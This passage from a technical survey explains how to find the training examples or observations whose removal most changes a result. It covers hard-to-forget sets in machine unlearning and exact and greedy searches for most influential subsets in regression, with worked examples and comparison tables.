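where ℓ is the loss. This keeps the loss low on the remaining data and pushes it up on the forget set. The upper level chooses the weights that make this fail, by minimising

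Σ wᵢ ℓ(θ(w); zᵢ)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The sum is small when the unlearned model still does well on the examples it should have forgotten. During the search, the weights can take any value between 0 and 1. At the end, the examples with the largest weights form the forget set.

The hard part is calculating how a change in the examples' weights affects the unlearned model. Fan and colleagues avoid this with a training method that uses only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in an example's weight almost never flips a sign, so the unlearned model stays the same and that part of the derivative is zero. Apart from the penalty, the derivative for each example is then its current loss. Each step therefore moves weight from examples with a high loss to those the model still gets right, and then the unlearning is repeated. Twenty rounds of ten passes through the data take about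 as much training as building the network once from scratch.

A network retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.3% of the removed pictures, while one retrained without the tenth that the search chose misclassified none of its removed pictures. Both had about the same accuracy on the test pictures. The chosen sets were also hard to unlearn for other network designs.

However, the retrained network had never seen the removed pictures, and it classified them correctly because the remaining data contained enough similar ones. In a collection of celebrity portraits, where blond hair is much more common among women, blond women made up a large part of the chosen set. Fan and colleagues suggest reconsidering retraining as the definition of exact unlearning. It seems more natural to doubt the measure, because accuracy on the forget set can't show whether a model has forgotten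 data that it would have classified correctly anyway.

How hard a set is to forget also depends on the unlearning method. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each of three fast methods and full retraining, averaged over four measures of forgetting and accuracy. The easiest sets come from the same search with its goal reversed.

| Method | Random sets | Hardest sets | Easiest sets |
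|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network on the remaining data | 2.0 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tune only the last layer | 4.4 | 0.1 | 27.2 |
| SalUn (trains on wrong labels for the forget set) | 1.9 | 24.5 | 11.9 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer left the network's answers on the forget set almost unchanged. On the hardest sets, this appears to match retraining perfectly, because the retrained network also classifies those pictures correctly. The method's failure shows on the easiest sets, where a retrained network misclassifies 43% of the pictures. Of the three methods, SalUn had the smallest gap from the retrained network on random sets and by far the largest on the hardest ones. The search is therefore better at detecting methods that change the model too much than methods that change it too little.

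The same problem affects a test in *MUBox* (2025), which concludes that every unlearning method it tried fails in the worst case. Even the model retrained from scratch kept 93.1% accuracy on the forget set, so high accuracy in this test doesn't show that a method failed to unlearn.

Interactions seem to matter less for forget sets than for poison sets. Fan and colleagues found sets of up to 34% of the training data that a network retrained without them still classified with no mistakes. When they mixed such a set with random pictures, the number of mistakes fell as the share of chosen pictures rose. If the network can classify a removed picture because thousands of similar ones remain, it matters little which other pictures are removed, at least until too few similar ones remain.

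Later studies have therefore ranked examples one at a time, but they disagree about which are hard to unlearn. *LoReUn* (2025) finds that unlearning methods do worse on the examples where the original model has the lowest loss. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) ranks examples by an upper limit on how much each one can change the trained model. Its top-ranked sets took longer to unlearn than sets chosen by three other scores. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also supports an earlier finding that examples the model has memorised more are harder to unlearn.

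Part of the disagreement arises because "hard to forget" describes two different problems. A common kind of picture is hard to forget because the model learns the same thing from the rest of the data, while a memorised oddity is hard because the model must lose what it memorised. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses a two-level search to find easy and hard reference examples, then rates other examples by comparing the internal circuits the model uses for them. Its hard examples are those that keep a low loss after unlearning, so its ratings may also mix the two problems.

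## Removing data from a statistical analysis

Statisticians ask which k observations would most change an analysis's conclusion if removed from the data set. This reverses the search for harmful examples to add. The slots hold the observations to remove, the pool is the data set itself, and each trial refits the analysis to the remaining data. If a study of thousands of households finds that small loans raise profits, but removing ten households would reverse the finding, it is risky to expect the same result elsewhere.

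Linear regression is a useful test of greedy searches because the global worst case can sometimes be computed and compared with the greedy answer. For one kind of regression, an exact method finds the global worst case without trying every set.

### Ranking observations by influence

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result would change if that weight began to fall. This rate is the observation's influence score. Their method removes the k observations with the largest scores in the chosen direction and predicts the total change by adding up their scores, much as influence methods do for poisoned examples. The method requires fitting the original analysis only once.

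They applied it to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had a score of 4.95, which implies that removing it would raise the estimate to 0.40. Refitting without it gave 0.4. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain. Both new estimates come from refitting, so they are correct even if the approximation used to choose the households is rough.

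One household could be enough because the Mexican estimate was only 0.77 standard errors from zero. The sum of any k scores is at most √k times the square root of the sum of all the squared scores, and that square root is essentially the usual robust standard error. By this approximation, reversing the sign of an estimate t standard errors from zero takes at least t² removals, or 25 for an estimate five standard errors away. The real number is usually higher, because k observations seldom account for nearly all the influence.

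Broderick and colleagues show that removing 1% of the data can shift an estimate by an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, even when the model is correct and there are no gross outliers. In the economics papers they examined, removing less than 1% of the data overturned some results, while others held even after 5% or 10% was removed.

### Where the ranking fails

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tests the ranking on data where removing at most 1% of the points can reverse the sign of a slope. It also tests a ranking by the exact effect of removing each point alone, and forward greedy construction, which removes the point with the largest exact effect, refits, recalculates every effect and repeats. The table shows whether each method found a set that reversed the sign.

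| Data | Points | Removed | Slope before | Slope after | Influence scores | Exact single effects | Forward greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant point | 1,001 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no | yes | yes |
| Two groups | 1,010 | 10 | 0.52 | −0.99 | no | no | yes |
| Bulk of points at nearly the same x | 1,010 | 10 | 7.40 | −1.04 | no | no | yes |
| Activity of two mouse genes | 65,539 | 172 | 0.536 | −0.003 | no | no | yes |
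| House prices and pool size | 340 | 3 | 208 | −7 | no | no | yes |
| Sparrow measurements | 130 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.40 | yes | yes | yes |

In the first data set, a thousand points follow a line with slope −1, and one more lies a million units away in both x and y. The distant point pulls the fitted line so close that its residual (its vertical distance from the line) is almost zero. Its influence score therefore predicts that removing it would change the slope by about two billionths, but the true change is 2. As a result, the method removes an ordinary point instead.

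The influence score is easy to correct when only one point is removed. Dividing the score by 1 − h gives the exact effect, where h is the point's leverage, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself.

The correction doesn't help with the two groups, where ten points lie far from the other thousand. Removing just one of the ten has a fairly small effect because the other nine keep the line in place, which statisticians call masking. Forward greedy construction still found all ten, because at every step one of them had the largest effect of any remaining point.

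Forward greedy construction passed all of these tests, and Huang and colleagues found failures only in artificial, adversarial data. But they included a real data set in the comparison only if at least one method had reversed the sign, so a data set where every method failed would have looked robust. They also counted any reversal as a success, so the tests don't show whether greedy selection found the most damaging set.

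### Masking and cancellation

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, calculate how strong masking can be. If a data set contains c identical copies of an observation, each with leverage h, removing all of them changes the estimate by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, the factor is 91, whereas additive effects would give 10. This is the reverse of diminishing returns, so the guarantee for submodular damage does not apply.

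Effects can also cancel. Suppose removing either of two points would lower a prediction. Removing one may tilt the fitted line so that the other point, which used to lie above the line, now lies below it. Removing that point as well then raises the prediction again. A ranking made once, on the full data, would choose both points, although removing only one lowers the prediction more.

Recalculating after each removal deals with this, because the second point's new score shows that removing it would now be counterproductive. Hu and colleagues prove for a particular family of data sets that recalculation finds the best pair under cancellation if the most influential single point belongs to that pair. If it doesn't, the search removes the wrong point first and can't put it back. This can happen with masking, when an isolated point has a larger effect than any one member of a cluster but a smaller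 effect than the whole cluster.

In their experiments, recalculation beat a single ranking at every set size for a regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Those comparisons don't show how close either method came to the worst set.

### The exact effect as a ratio

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for a single coefficient. Take a line through the origin with slope β, fitted by least squares, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − βxᵢ be the residual of observation i. Least squares chooses β so that the products xᵢrᵢ add up to zero. For a set S of observations to remove, define

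W(S) = the sum of xᵢrᵢ over the removed observations,

G(S) = the sum of xᵢ² over the remaining observations.

Once S is gone, the remaining products add up to −W(S) instead of zero. Lowering the slope by δ adds δxᵢ² to each remaining product, so their sum returns to zero when

δ = W(S) / G(S).

This is the exact change in the slope. Konrad and Kuschnig call W(S) the removed score and G(S) the remaining curvature, which measures how strongly the remaining data determine the slope. Removing a set can change the slope a lot because its members pull the slope strongly in one direction, or because little data is left to determine the slope without them. The influence ranking reflects only the first effect, because it divides by the curvature of the full data instead of G(S).

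The formula also explains masking. Write wᵢ = xᵢrᵢ and cᵢ = xᵢ². Adding observation i to S increases the change by

(wᵢG + cᵢW) / (G(G − cᵢ)),

where W and G are the values for S. The term cᵢW grows with the score that the search has already removed, so an observation with a small score of its own can become important later. If wᵢ and W are both positive, the whole expression is positive. Cancellation between two observations that each lower the slope therefore requires at least one more coefficient, such as an intercept that is also refitted.

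### Finding the worst set exactly

W and G are each simple sums, but their ratio is not, so one can't just rank the observations once. The algorithm uses a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 for maximising ratios:

1. Set η, the current estimate of the largest possible change, to zero.
2. Give each observation the score wᵢ + ηcᵢ and select the k highest.
3. Set η to W/G for the selected set.
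4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops changing.

The first round uses the same ranking as the influence scores. Later rounds give more credit for curvature.

To see why the result is exact, suppose the current set has ratio η, so W − ηG = 0. Any set with a higher ratio has W − ηG above zero. Apart from a constant, W − ηG is the sum of the scores wᵢ + ηcᵢ over the set, so taking the k highest scores maximises it. If the maximum is zero, no set has a higher ratio than the current one.

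Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate the problem with five points, of which the search must remove three. Removing point A has the largest effect of any single removal, so forward greedy construction selects it first and can never drop it. The best set, however, is the three leftmost points, which mask one another's effects. Removing all three makes the fitted line flat.

The following coordinates, invented for illustration, behave in the same way. Three points lie together at (−3, −3), A is at (2, 3) and B is at (1, −6). The slope through the origin is 27/32, or 0.84. Removing A lowers it to 0.75, while removing one of the left points lowers it only to 0.78. Forward greedy construction removes A and then two left points, which gives a slope of 0.3. Removing all three left points gives a slope of 0. The exact algorithm finds this set in its second round and confirms it in the third:

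| Point | cᵢ | Score at η = 0 | Score at η = 0.54 | Score at η = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each left point | 9 | 1.41 | 6.30 | 9.00 |
| A | 4 | 2.63 | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| B | 1 | −6.84 | −6.30 | −6.00 |

A replacement search that started from the greedy set would also succeed here, because exchanging A for the third left point lowers the slope from 0.3 to 0. Such a search can never get stuck on this kind of problem. If a better set exists, its scores at the current η have a higher total than those of the current set, so it must contain an observation that scores higher than one of those it would replace. Exchanging just those two raises W − ηG above zero, which means the new set has a higher ratio. A single replacement can therefore improve every set short of the global worst case, unlike in the nine-set example, where the search got stuck at 62%. Greedy construction fails on these problems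 because it never undoes a choice, not because it changes one observation at a time.

### How often greedy selection missed

Konrad and Kuschnig first compared the methods on simulated data sets of up to 50 observations, with at most three removals, where they could try every set. They ran more than 10,000 simulations of each design, including designs with heavy tails and built-in masking. The exact algorithm always found the best set. Greedy selection "sometimes" chose a worse one, but they don't say how often or how much worse.

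They then revisited seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one. Removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. The most damaging set of one size was often not contained in the most damaging set of the next size, a pattern that greedy selection can't reproduce. Even so, the greedy sets usually changed the estimate by nearly as much as the most damaging sets did.

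A trial in Mongolia was the clearest exception. When the aim was to lower the estimated effect, the best set changed abruptly at one size, and from that size on the greedy sets had less effect than the exact ones. When the aim was to raise the estimate, the greedy sets differed from the exact ones but had almost the same effect. In the team's other data sets, such as those on wine quality and house prices, greedy selection also usually came close in effect but often chose different observations. Greedy selection is therefore often reliable enough for judging how fragile a result is, but there is more reason to use the exact method when the aim is to inspect the responsible observations.

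The exact method is also faster. With a million observations and 100,000 removals, it took less than a fifth of a second. Across all sizes in the speed test, it typically needed three rounds and never more than six.

Some set is always the most influential, so a large effect alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with the data. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, propose a test for influence beyond what chance would produce. One case that prompted the work is a finding that rugged terrain, which generally hinders economic development, helps it in Africa. That result may depend on two small island nations. The test sets the suspect observations aside, divides the rest into blocks, uses a greedy search to find the largest influence in each block, and fits a distribution to these maxima. If the greedy search missed the most influential sets in the blocks, the test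 would underestimate chance influence and make the suspect set look too unusual.

### Beyond a single coefficient

Most regressions include an intercept and other variables. The exact method first subtracts from x and y whatever those variables predict, then holds the residuals fixed while it removes observations. It therefore finds the worst set for this simplified problem, which may not be the worst set for the full regression. If only a few of several thousand observations are removed, the intercept hardly changes and the difference between the two problems is small.

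When the intercept is refitted after each removal, a replacement search can get stuck again. Suppose that four treated people have outcomes of 10, 10, 10 and 0, and four untreated people have outcomes of 0, 0, 0 and 8. The estimated effect of treatment is the difference between the two averages, 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. Removing the three untreated people with outcomes of 0 changes the estimate to −0.5. Replacing any one person in this removed set makes the estimate positive, so the search stops there. Removing the three treated people with outcomes of 10 would lower the estimate further, to −2. Forward greedy construction happens to find this better set.

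With several coefficients, the remaining curvature is a matrix instead of a number. The change in one coefficient is then no longer a ratio of two simple sums, so the exact algorithm does not apply.

Neural networks are even further from this form. No formula gives a network's weights after some of its training data are removed, and each example's effect on the weights changes as the weights change. There is usually no single best set of weights, so two training runs on the same data can give different networks. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the effect of each removal by training five networks with the data and five without, then comparing the averages. Because repeating this after every removal takes so much computation, they used approximations to choose the examples.

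Konrad and Kuschnig applied their method to the output of a language model, but left the model unchanged. They took 5,749 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, and fitted a regression to predict the ratings from the model's similarity measure. For one pair of headlines, the regression predicted a similarity of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they had to remove 2,545 pairs to push the prediction above 1. The calculation is exact for the regression, but it doesn't show how the prediction depends on the model's training text.
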